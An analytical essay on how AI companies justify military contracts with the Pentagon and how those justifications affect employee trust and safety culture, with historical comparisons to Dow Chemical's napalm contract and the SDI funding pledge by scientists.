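# How AI Companies Justify Military Contracts, and What It Does to Trust and Internal Safety Culture

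## Military AI contracts, the reasons companies give for them, and what safety culture means

Military AI contracts are agreements by technology companies to supply artificial intelligence to armed forces. The best-known ones today are American. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI provide the US defence department (the Pentagon) with general-purpose models, the kind that also run public chatbots. Anthropic did too before it and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and that Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work a year later.

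A company that changes course like this has to explain the change to its staff, potential hires and the public. Its justification is the reason it gives for taking or refusing military work. Companies gave such justifications long before AI. In the 1960s, Dow Chemical had to defend its napalm contract to students on the campuses where it recruited. AI developers also ask people to believe their claims about the safety of their models, and outsiders can check very little of what they claim. Employees who discover that their company gave a false explanation for a Pentagon contract may trust its safety promises less and report fewer problems, or they may treat the two matters separately.

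### What the companies sell

The most ordinary product is a chatbot for office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified use, opened in December 2025 and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). User counts don't measure how useful the tools are, and one official said that he or she could get as much done in twenty minutes at home with Anthropic's model, Claude, as in four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

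Companies also sell prototypes. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the Pentagon may spend on it, but the company may receive far less.

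The announcement gave little detail, and The Intercept sued to get the paperwork, more than 400 pages, much of it heavily redacted. The four companies had agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faced, to guide their development work. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, take part in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest.

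Anthropic's award was an "other transaction" agreement, a contract outside the government's main purchasing rulebook. According to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), ordinary federal contracts come with default clauses and a dispute procedure, while an other-transaction agreement contains only the terms the two sides negotiate. A limit on use therefore exists only if one side proposed it and the other accepted it.

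The prototypes became the basis of the tools now in classified deployment, where a model runs on government networks for secret material. Claude was the first frontier model on those networks, partly through Maven Smart System, a military platform from Palantir. The supplier may see little or nothing of what happens on such a network. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

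### The any-lawful-use clause

AI developers usually attach a usage policy to their models that lists what customers may not do. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025, set out to end this practice for its own purchases (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The deadline applied to the Pentagon's own buyers, not to companies deciding whether to accept the terms, although any company that wanted a contract would encounter the wording sooner or later.

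An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for every purpose it considers legal. Suppose a supplier says it will not permit mass domestic surveillance. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon regularly acquires commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. If Pentagon lawyers conclude that a model may lawfully analyse those data, the contract gives the supplier no grounds to object. Warren adds that no law forbids the military to use lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite that directive.

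Supporters of the clause argue first from democratic authority. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* grants that the standard can look right at first, because governments have legal duties to their citizens and exist to serve the public interest, but then disputes it. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as arguing that one company cannot be allowed to control the rules of the US military. Commanders also worry that a supplier with a veto might disable a model in the middle of an operation.

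Suppliers can still properly ask for limits. Negotiated restrictions are "basic procurement law", according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Tillipman objects to the clause mainly because of timing. The government acts on its own reading of the law, and the contractor can dispute it afterwards, perhaps for years and usually for money. That leaves the safety stack (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that a supplier places around a model) as the one limit that could work at the moment of use. It is unsettled whether the clause overrides the safety stack too, though Tillipman reads the memo as a sign that the Pentagon wants it to. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memo, adds that the clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government, and that in the same memo Hegseth set up a board to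 waive the government's own checks.

Anthropic rejected the clause. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. A lower court rejected a parallel finding, but a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The official text, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now names SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports give seven companies because the morning's press release did not include Oracle, which joined a few hours later, according to an update to Breaking Defense's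 *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Four days after the announcement, AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) still listed Google and six others.

The eight deals differ, since some of the companies make models and others mainly supply chips or computing. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. Breaking Defense reported that some firms were still finalising their contracts on the day of the announcement, and the Pentagon gave no start dates or payments. In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. She complained that Congress and the public had learned almost nothing beyond the phrase about lawful use. Anyone who wants to compare a company's description of its contract with the contract itself therefore depends on lawsuits, leaks and what the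 company chooses to publish.

### Six kinds of justification

Most defences of military work fall into six categories. Each defence contains a claim that someone who wasn't involved in the decision could check. The examples come from The Intercept, Tillipman and the War Department.

| Justification | Example | Fact that would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| The work is limited or harmless | Google said its 2025 award would spread AI agents "across enterprise systems" | A contract or record of use that covers targeting, weapons or surveillance |
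| Elected governments decide | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff: "You do not get to make operational decisions" | Legislators who cannot find out what the military does with the model, or officials who ignore the law |
| Adversaries make it necessary | The Pentagon said that it and its suppliers consider American leadership in AI "indispensable to national security" | A rival without the feared capability, or contracted work that does nothing to counter it |
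| Safeguards prevent misuse | OpenAI said its tools refuse uses that cross its red lines | A forbidden use that went through, or a term that lets the customer remove the safeguards |
| Taking part gives influence | Altman hoped that having the best models would make the government put up with OpenAI's safety stack | A record of objections with no decision that changed because of them |
| Someone less careful would do it otherwise | Altman expected a rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want" | No rival able to do the work, or a replacement that accepted equal limits |

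Vague claims are hard to disprove. The contracts that The Intercept obtained mention warfighting and "autonomous systems", which go well beyond the office efficiency Google cited. But Google also referred to "defense challenges" in the same sentence, so its statement was more incomplete than false. Companies' claims about what they refuse to do need the same scrutiny. Tillipman notes that Anthropic says mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons were never among the uses in its Pentagon contracts. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI were still proclaiming firm red lines on such weapons long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. Both statements can be true, because an autonomous system may be network-defence software or a drone that only takes pictures. So much of the text is blacked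 out that outsiders cannot tell which kind of system the parties had in mind.

The appeal to elected government combines a principle, that armed force should answer to people whom voters can remove, with a factual claim, that elected people oversee what the military does with the model. No document could refute the principle, but Warren's letter is evidence against the factual claim. That evidence is limited, because she is a critic of the administration and one senator's complaint does not establish that no committee has seen the terms. The appeal is also hard to reconcile with the promise of influence. A company that leaves every decision to the government has little influence to offer, and one that helps shape Pentagon strategy, as expected under the 2025 contracts, is doing more than deferring. Altman answered by separating technical advice, which the Pentagon wants, from opinions on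 whether an operation is a good idea, which it does not. This distinction is coherent, but it leaves a much smaller promise than an employee might take the word "influence" to mean.

Claims about adversaries are probably the hardest to test, since much of the evidence is secret and the rest concerns the future. Hegseth wrote in the Department of War memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what its makers intend), but he didn't estimate either risk.

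Anthropic's exclusion comes close to a natural test of the argument that a less careful rival will step in if a company refuses. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Toh and Mullins, writing in late October, still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. So rivals did step in, but the change took more than half a year. Outsiders cannot judge whether these rivals are less careful because they cannot read the contract terms. The argument also has a logical weakness, which is that it can be self-fulfilling. If every company expects the others to sign, each has a reason to sign.

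### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a test with safety systems switched off, on a reactor whose design flaws nobody had properly explained to them. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used the term that year in its report on the resulting accident. Its 1991 report, INSAG-4, defined safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that gives plant safety, "as an overriding priority", the attention it deserves. According to INSAG-4, those at the top must state a safety policy and fund it, managers must make responsibilities clear and reward good practice, and everyone must keep a questioning attitude.

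James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, concentrated on whether people report problems, which is easier to observe than their attitudes. He argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that an organisation with few accidents cannot learn much from them, so it has to learn from slips and near misses that only its staff know about. Staff will report these if the process is easy and confidential, if they get a prompt answer, and if the people who collect the reports are not the people who hand out punishment. In what Reason called a just culture, staff trust that they can admit an honest mistake, but they also know that they will be punished for recklessness.

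At an AI company, safety culture is the shared habits that determine whether people raise safety problems and whether anyone acts on them. The comparison with a reactor is limited because some objections at an AI company are about policy rather than hazards. An engineer who finds that a model misidentifies vehicles in satellite images has a hazard to report. A colleague who thinks the company should not help to fight a war disagrees with a policy, and managers can reject her objection without safety culture having failed. Both probably go to the same managers, and their complaints can overlap, as when someone doubts that a filter will keep working on a network the company cannot monitor.

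### Voice, exit and costly signals

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how people respond when an organisation disappoints them in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can protest from within, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. British staff of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used voice when they asked for union recognition in May 2026. AFP reported that their demands included an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Managers take protest more seriously when they believe the protesters might leave. But the people who care most tend to leave first, and the protest then loses its best advocates. Those who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Their colleagues cast them as the resident dissenters, heard them out and then discounted what they said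 because it was predictable.

Staff and outsiders also have to judge whether a company means what it says. A costly signal is an act that convinces because it would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. Michael Spence worked out the logic for job applicants in 1973, and the same logic applies to companies. Suppose being believed is worth *B* to a company, and an act would cost a sincere company *S* and an insincere one *I*. Staff and outsiders can use the act to tell the two apart when *S* < *B* < *I*, because only the sincere company gains by it.

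Refusing a contract can meet this condition because a sincere company loses less by refusing than an insincere one. Both give up the same revenue, but the sincere company also avoids work it thinks is wrong. However, refusing can also attract customers, and the more it attracts, the less the refusal reveals about motive. Tillipman notes that a user boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store in early 2026. Signing a contract can also signal sincerity if the company publishes the whole contract or gives an independent auditor access, since this does fairly little harm to an honest company and a great deal to a dishonest one.

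### How a justification could affect safety culture

Military contracts can affect safety culture by changing how far employees trust management. Most employees cannot read the Pentagon contract, and few see every safety test, so they rely on management's account of both. If management's explanation of the contract turns out to be false, employees have a reason to doubt what else it tells them, including about safety. A manager who openly tells staff that the model may help select targets will lose the approval of some of them but may well keep their trust.

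Employees also watch what happens to colleagues who object. Speaking up looks useful if a protest changes a contract, pointless if the company ignores a letter, and dangerous if it fires an organiser. These outcomes can also influence whether an engineer with no opinion on military work reports a faulty safety test.

The last way military contracts can affect safety culture is by changing who joins and who leaves the company. Opponents of military work may resign or never apply. People who want democracies to have the best AI may find the company more attractive, and they could see refusing a contract as a breach of trust. The effect on safety is hard to predict. New staff from aviation or defence may bring the habit of formal incident reporting, but much depends on whether the people who left were the ones who raised problems with the models.

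Case histories can show such mechanisms at work, but they cannot prove that a contract changed a company's safety culture, because nobody can observe the same company in the same year without the contract. AI developers have also grown fast and raced one another to release models, and either could weaken safety habits without a military contract. The cases people remember are mostly those in which somebody protested, and employees who resign explain themselves in public more often than employees who stay. A well-documented case can at least establish the order of events. If staff had stopped believing management before the contract, the contract did not start the distrust.

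## Dow Chemical and napalm, 1965–1969

Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it hits and keeps burning. Harvard scientists developed it with the US Army in 1942, and American forces used it in the Second World War and in Korea. In 1965 the Air Force developed a new version containing the plastic polystyrene, and the government asked Dow Chemical of Midland, Michigan, a leading polystyrene producer, to bid for the contract. Dow's president, Herbert Doan, gave this account in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow* (1967), a statement for the company magazine. Dow made the napalm at a small plant in Torrance, California. Other firms made it too but stopped after protests and bad publicity, according to a company profile by the reference publisher EBSCO. By 1967 Dow was the only supplier.

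The contract was a tiny part of Dow's business. Doan put it at about $5 million in 1966, less than half of 1% of sales and an even smaller share of profits. In autumn 1967 TIME put it at $5.17 million for the year so far, against worldwide sales of $1,034 million, and reported that about 100 of Dow's 35,000 employees worked on napalm. These numbers probably all came from Dow. But even the highest estimate from a critic, $10 million for 1969, would have been well under 1% of sales.

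### Why the protesters went after recruiters

The campaign began in California in 1966, when the Redwood City Committee Against Napalm tried to stop construction of a napalm bomb factory. The committee lost in court, but its defeat set off a national campaign against Dow, according to HistoryNet. By then, reports of burned civilians were reaching ordinary households. The Pop History Dig quotes an American surgeon, Richard Perry, who wrote in the women's magazine *Redbook* in January 1967 that nothing in his long career had prepared him for seeing Vietnamese women and children burned by napalm.

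Most students could not reach the Torrance plant, but Dow's recruiters came to their campuses. In the 1967–68 school year, 15 full-time recruiters and 250 technical and professional employees planned to visit 330 campuses and hold more than 11,000 interviews. Dow needed these visits because chemical engineers were scarce. Its public relations director at the time, Ned Brandt, later said in an oral history that the protesters wanted someone they could attack in America rather than in Vietnam (*E.N. (Ned) Brandt*, Brandt and Bohning, 1992).

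The best-known clash took place at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. Students there had blocked offices over a Dow visit in February 1967, and on 17 October about 125 people picketed peacefully. The university's *Timeline* gives an hour-by-hour account of the next day. Recruiters arrived at the Commerce Building at 8.30 a.m. Two hours later dozens of students sat down in the corridors and blocked the doors, and by eleven about 200 people filled one hallway. When a student tried to get to his interview, demonstrators turned him away and one held him by the neck. The campus police chief, Ralph Hanson, tried to arrest a man, gave up when the crowd held on to him, and called the city police.

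City officers came with helmets and riot sticks. Early in the afternoon Hanson declared the assembly unlawful, but nobody left, and attempts to negotiate failed. Police then went in, hit protesters with their sticks and dragged them out. Witnesses disagreed about whether the crowd had surged at the officers first and whether the force was excessive. Outside, demonstrators threw rocks and bricks, and at two o'clock the city's police chief ordered tear gas. TIME reported at least 65 people hurt and nine students arrested, while the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)* lists 75 protesters and ten police officers injured.

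That evening more than 3,000 students voted to boycott classes until the university barred city police from campus and promised not to punish the leaders of the sit-in. Neither demand was about napalm, and many students had turned against the police and the administration, so the size of the later protests in Madison is a poor measure of how students felt about Dow. The state assembly condemned the demonstration as an abuse of academic freedom.

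Other universities had similar trouble that autumn. At Harvard, 250 students shut a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours. The University of Illinois disciplined 47 students after a sit-in, expelling seven of them, according to the university library's *Academic Freedom and Free Speech at U of I*.

### Dow's argument

Dow answered its critics at length. An official statement, quoted in 1970 in The New York Review of Books, called the company "a supplier of goods to the Defense Department and not a policymaker". Doan's article gave a longer defence. Richard Barker, a Dow lawyer, made the same case to several hundred Michigan law students in November 1967, and the *Ann Arbor News* covered the meeting in *Dow Chemical Recruiter Triggers U-M Teach-In* (1967). Taken together, the three amount to one argument:

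1. American soldiers in Vietnam need napalm, and Dow is able to make it.
2. An elected government, which answers to the people, decides whether to fight and with what weapons.
3. It is not a company's place to judge military tactics and strategy.
4. A good corporate citizen therefore supplies what its government asks for in wartime.

This is the first full version of the appeal to elected government, and Microsoft later used much the same reasoning about its own military work. Dow backed the argument with its sales figures, because Doan could say the company was acting on principle if napalm earned it almost nothing. The figures make greed an unlikely motive, but they also mean that Dow could have given up the contract without losing much money.

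Some soldiers agreed with the first step of Dow's argument. Doan quoted a Medal of Honor winner who wrote that the infantry needed napalm and were thankful for it, and a captain who said it had saved countless American lives. Dow chose which letters to print, but there is no reason to think the writers were insincere. On campus, the dean of Michigan's law school, Francis Allen, accused those petitioning against Dow of picking a scapegoat. His colleague Joseph Sax replied that they had picked a symbol, as opponents of segregation had done when they boycotted the Montgomery bus company.

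Alfred Conrad, a third Michigan law professor, disputed the second step's factual claim that the government was responsive to voters. He said that people like him had worked to keep a man who would have bombed North Vietnam out of the White House, and that "we have been swindled". The American bombing of North Vietnam began in February 1965, a few months after the election. But Conrad accepted much of Dow's third step. He did not want company boards to push their own views on national policy. He thought they should respond to pressure from customers and employees, and that opponents of the war should work mainly through political parties.

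Dow also had to answer the charge that American forces used napalm indiscriminately against civilians. Doan relied on a letter from the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who denied the charge and said that the military took painstaking precautions. McNamara was hardly a neutral witness, since he was Dow's customer. Dow later canvassed 100 doctors who had returned from Vietnam, and its chairman, Carl Gerstacker, told shareholders that they had reported only two cases of napalm burns. That figure is hard to reconcile with Perry's account. The survey was also a poor measure of the true number of victims, because it would have missed people who died in the villages or never reached an American doctor.

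### The Nuremberg objection

Critics told Dow that "only following orders" had not excused German industrialists in the trials at Nuremberg after 1945. Doan addressed the charge in his article. He rejected any comparison between the American government and Hitler's because, he said, the American government still represented its people. He said that Dow had made its own moral judgment of the government's long-range goals and supported them, rather than following blindly. He added that Dow would stop if despotic leaders led the country away from its historic purposes, and that the company was willing to stand judgment if history proved it wrong.

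The essay in The New York Review of Books made the objection much more forcefully. The writer was one of more than 65 people suing Dow to stop it from making such weapons, so he wasn't a neutral observer either. He pointed out that the Nuremberg Principles, the rules drawn from the trials, hold people responsible for a crime even if their government ordered it, as long as they had a real moral choice. A soldier under fire has little choice, yet the United States was court-martialling soldiers for killing civilians in Vietnam. A company given a business order is much freer to refuse, so in his view it should bear more responsibility.

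The legal argument was a stretch. The author admitted that the tribunals had tied these crimes to aggressive war, and that he wanted to extend the principles to companies rather than apply a settled rule. He also had to show that particular uses of napalm in Vietnam were crimes, but he claimed only that some reported uses seemed to fit the definition. Many armies had used napalm by then with little international protest.

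It was stronger as a moral argument, and Doan's first answer did not address it. An elected government can still order a criminal act, and the soldiers on trial served the same elected government as Dow. His promise to stop if despots took over did not cover a legitimate government using a weapon unlawfully. Dow also had a choice. Doan wrote that his board had reconsidered the contract and decided that "there could be no other choice" but to continue, yet other manufacturers had already stopped.

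Doan's second answer is hard to reconcile with the official statement. The statement presented Dow as only a supplier, with no business judging the aims of a war. Doan's answer implied that Dow had judged those aims and approved of them. It could therefore also have disapproved, and critics could fairly ask for its reasons. Gerstacker took Doan's position openly at the annual meeting in May 1969. "Don't accuse us of not making a moral decision," he told protesters, according to The Michigan Daily's *Dartmouth, CCNY struck by violence* (1969). But he also said they should be ashamed to ask Dow to deny an elected government what it needed to win, so he still relied partly on deference to the government.

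### What the protests did to the company

Brandt counted 226 major campus disturbances over three school years. The Pop History Dig gives a similar figure of more than 200 between 1966 and 1970, though it may come from the same company tally. Brandt was speaking more than twenty years later and made mistakes. He said that people had died in the protests at Wisconsin, but the university reports only injuries on 18 October. A researcher died in Madison in 1970, when four protesters bombed a building that housed an Army mathematics centre. Brandt also claimed that Dow's recruiters were always able to do their work, but TIME reported disrupted interviews at four universities in a single autumn, and Doan wrote that Dow postponed or cancelled visits when colleges asked.

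The best recruiting figures also came from Dow. TIME reported in 1968 that Dow's recruiters had held 9,595 campus interviews between September and the start of March, 900 (about 10%) more than a year earlier. College placement officers suggested that the publicity might have helped. Many students apparently signed up to defy the demonstrators or to defend Dow's right to recruit.

But interview counts don't measure hiring, and students who signed up to make a point may not have wanted the job. The only evidence on hiring is TIME's report from the previous autumn that Dow was signing up graduates at about the same pace as the year before. Nobody published the number of offers Dow made or the share that students accepted. Doan said he could see no drop in the quality of the candidates, but he conceded that Dow might have lost outstanding future scientists. The chief recruiter, Ramon Rolf, worried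 about the "bright, sensitive" student who sees a mob and stays away. Interview counts cannot measure that loss, because the total could rise even if the students who cared most about the uses of chemistry avoided Dow and others took their places.

Duane Koch, a Wisconsin student who joined Dow, recalls that nobody mentioned napalm in his interview. He never worked on it, stayed at the company for about 34 years, and spent about a decade recruiting at his old university without encountering a protest.

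Brandt recalled that, in Dow's own research, 38% of the public had heard of the company just before the protests and about 93% had within three years. The research measured recognition rather than approval. Doan complained that people now knew Dow only as the company that made napalm. He could find no effect on sales, although some shareholders had sold their stock in protest.

There is little evidence about Dow's own staff. In August 1966, when protesters marched in Midland, a worker gave them a memo that management had addressed to all employees and posted on bulletin boards. According to Fifth Estate (1966), management explained in the memo that Midland made the polystyrene for the napalm, disclaimed responsibility for how the military used it, and asked staff to ignore the emotional protests of a few people. The marchers got little response from the workers. In London, a radical group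 obtained a list of Dow's staff and tried to persuade them one by one to resign in public, but Brandt said none did.

If he was right, few employees quit, at least in that office. But employees can object to a contract and still keep a job they need, and nobody seems to have asked them whether they objected. Management also kept some information from most employees. Brandt's department reported on past protests and warned of new ones in an internal bulletin called *Napalm News*, but sent it only to about fifty top managers and others directly involved. Many recruiters checked into motels as "Robert Miller" so that students could not find them.

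### The shareholder case

In 1968 the Medical Committee for Human Rights, a group of health workers from the civil rights movement, received five Dow shares as a gift. It used them to request a shareholder vote on a proposal that Dow not sell napalm unless the buyer gave reasonable assurance that nobody would use it on human beings. Dow replied that the request had come too late for that year. In 1969 the committee proposed that Dow not make napalm at all, and Dow refused to include the proposal in its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before they vote.

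Dow's lawyer justified the refusal by arguing that the choice of products and customers was ordinary business, which belongs to managers, and that the proposal promoted a general political cause. As evidence that the proposal was political, he noted that protesters had singled out Dow even though it was not among the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors that year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, let the refusal stand, and the committee went to court.

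In July 1970, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that it could review the SEC's decision, and it sent the case back for a properly reasoned one. In the court's opinion, Judge Edward Tamm (1970) used Dow's public defence against it. Managers had said repeatedly that they kept making napalm in spite of business considerations, and that it hurt the company's public relations and recruiting. If so, Tamm reasoned, they were relying on their moral and political views rather than their business expertise, and were no better qualified on such questions than the shareholders who owned the company. He did not decide whether napalm was wrong or order Dow to hold a vote.

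Dow's claim that it made napalm as a matter of principle was meant to reassure students, but it damaged the company in court. The claim was also hard to reconcile with Doan's assurance that recruiting was holding up. The committee had stressed recruiting in its first letter, citing company statements that talented graduates were getting harder to hire. Both accounts could be partly true if Dow was finding enough recruits but working harder to get them.

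The SEC appealed to the Supreme Court. In the meantime, Dow put the proposal to its shareholders in May 1971, and less than 3% of those voting supported it. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the court in January 1972 that the dispute was now moot, and the court set the earlier ruling aside. Justice William Douglas dissented because Dow still claimed the right to refuse the proposal in future. By the time of the vote, Dow had not made napalm for two years, so the result is weak evidence of what shareholders had thought during the protests.

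### How the contract ended

The contract expired in May 1969, the same month Gerstacker defended napalm at the annual meeting. Dow did not publicize the expiration. TIME's *Dow Drops Napalm* reported that, months later, students at Notre Dame locked up a Dow recruiter to protest napalm, which the company no longer made.

The New York Review of Books reported in an essay that Dow had allowed American Electric of Los Angeles to outbid it, and asked why good citizenship had not moved Dow to keep the contract if the money mattered so little. Doan had called it "unthinkable" not to supply what soldiers needed while the country was sending them to war, and in 1969 the war was still going on. But Dow's official statement promised supplies only when the government had chosen Dow as the supplier, so losing a bid did not break that promise.

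Dow never conceded that the protests or the shareholder campaign had affected its decision. The legal historian Sarah Haan (2019), in *Civil Rights and Shareholder Activism*, thinks they almost certainly did. The timing and the small amount of money at stake support her view, but neither rules out that Dow simply lost the bid. If Dow did want to escape the controversy, leaving quietly was a poor way to do it, because the company could not win back critics who had not heard about the decision. However, announcing it might have looked like an admission that the critics had been right.

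The military continued to obtain napalm. Science for the People's *Who Are the Mad Bombers?* lists a $9.2 million contract that American Electric received in October 1969 for napalm-filled firebombs.

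## Scientists who refused missile-defence money, 1985–1986

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, aimed to develop a shield of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to run most of the battle because it would be so short. According to *Summer Study 1985* (1985) by the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the programme on computing, a missile is easiest to spot in the few minutes while its engines burn. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps among decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to hit them, as they fall through the atmosphere, may last 40 seconds.

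Dow already knew how to make what it sold the Pentagon, but nobody knew how to make the missile-defence shield. The Pentagon therefore planned to spend $26 billion on research and development over five years, and it wanted university scientists to do some of the work.

### Contracts as endorsements

James Ionson, who ran the SDI office's innovative science programme, also wanted the universities to take part because of their reputations. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reported in July 1985 that he had said academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program".

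Paul Gray, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), publicly accused the office of trying to cut short an unresolved public debate by using MIT and other universities as "political instruments". "This university will not be so used," he said. But Gray did not refuse the money. A few days earlier, MIT's provost, Francis Low, had explained that professors could work on whatever they liked if the contract did not restrict publication or access, and that their choices did not commit anyone else. Cornell went a little further and required researchers to state in their SDI proposals that sponsors could not use the university's name in publicity.

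David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that disclaimers would not help, because Congress would see every application for funds as scientific approval. He was probably right about how Congress would see the applications, but a list of contracts was almost worthless as evidence of what scientists believed. J.R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, took SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals, and Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that Shealy did not see the programme as being about shooting down missiles at all.

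### The pledge

David Wright, a postdoc at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began the campaign to refuse the money in May 1985. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar petition at the University of Illinois, and the two efforts merged. In the national petition, which the American Physical Society (APS) has kept, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that anyone who took part would "lend their institution's name to a program of dubious scientific validity" just when the programme needed prestigious names to win over Congress. They therefore promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and urged others to do the same. Their refusal was a direct answer to Ionson, who had hoped for their endorsement.

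Some opponents at Cornell first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus, but they dropped the idea, and the pledge bound only its signers. Even so, Jack Ruina, who also had deep worries about the goals of SDI, warned against putting pressure on colleagues (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*). A physicist who wanted the money might well have felt such pressure in a department where most colleagues had signed.

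At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed the pledge by the end of September, and at Princeton 42 of 56 had signed by October, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) put the share at Harvard at one third. By May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, and claimed majorities in 59 physics departments (Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). Computer scientists at Berkeley made a similar promise in Thompson, Lawler and colleagues' *Statement on Star Wars* (1985). In October 1986 The Christian Science Monitor reported nearly 7,000 signers of the national pledge, including nearly 60% of the faculty in 20 top physics departments, according to a note accompanying an archived copy of the Berkeley statement.

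Only people who agreed with the petition signed it, so it doesn't show what physicists in general thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to question 549 physicists picked at random from the APS directory. They thought SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it, the kind of work the signers were refusing to do, by 77% to 21%.

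Signing the pledge showed more commitment from some scientists than from others, because some had more funding to lose. At Cornell, the researchers most likely to get SDI money worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, while a cosmologist who signed gave up very little. But signing could also have put other defence funding at risk. Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defence, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he was not keen to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research".

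Scientists at industrial and government laboratories had less freedom to refuse than professors did. They had little say over who paid for their work, and for some of them, refusing would have amounted to promising to resign. Those who objected instead sent Congress *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which disputed the "erroneous impression" that scientists supported SDI almost unanimously. Staff at AI companies are in much the same position as these laboratory scientists.

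### Recruiting and the budget

The pledge does not seem to have left the programme short of researchers. The SDI office's first appeal to universities, in the spring of 1985, drew about 3,000 inquiries. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell, where the campaign began, estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. In June 1986 Physics Today found that the share of physics research paid for by the SDI office, or by the Pentagon as a whole, was still growing while the petitions spread. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said that only a small percentage of people in engineering and technical fields had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic anyway.

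Worden had an interest in playing down the pledge, but the Cornell estimate supports him. Many physicists signed, but the programme mostly needed engineers. The totals, like Dow's interview counts, cannot show whether the best people stayed away.

The signers also wanted to persuade Congress, which did cut the administration's request for the 1987 budget year from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Scribner, in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, attributed such cuts to the programme's declining technical credibility and to anger over the administration's new reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The pledge may have contributed to the decline in credibility, but so did expert studies and a resignation that newspapers reported a few weeks after the campaign began.

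### David Parnas resigns

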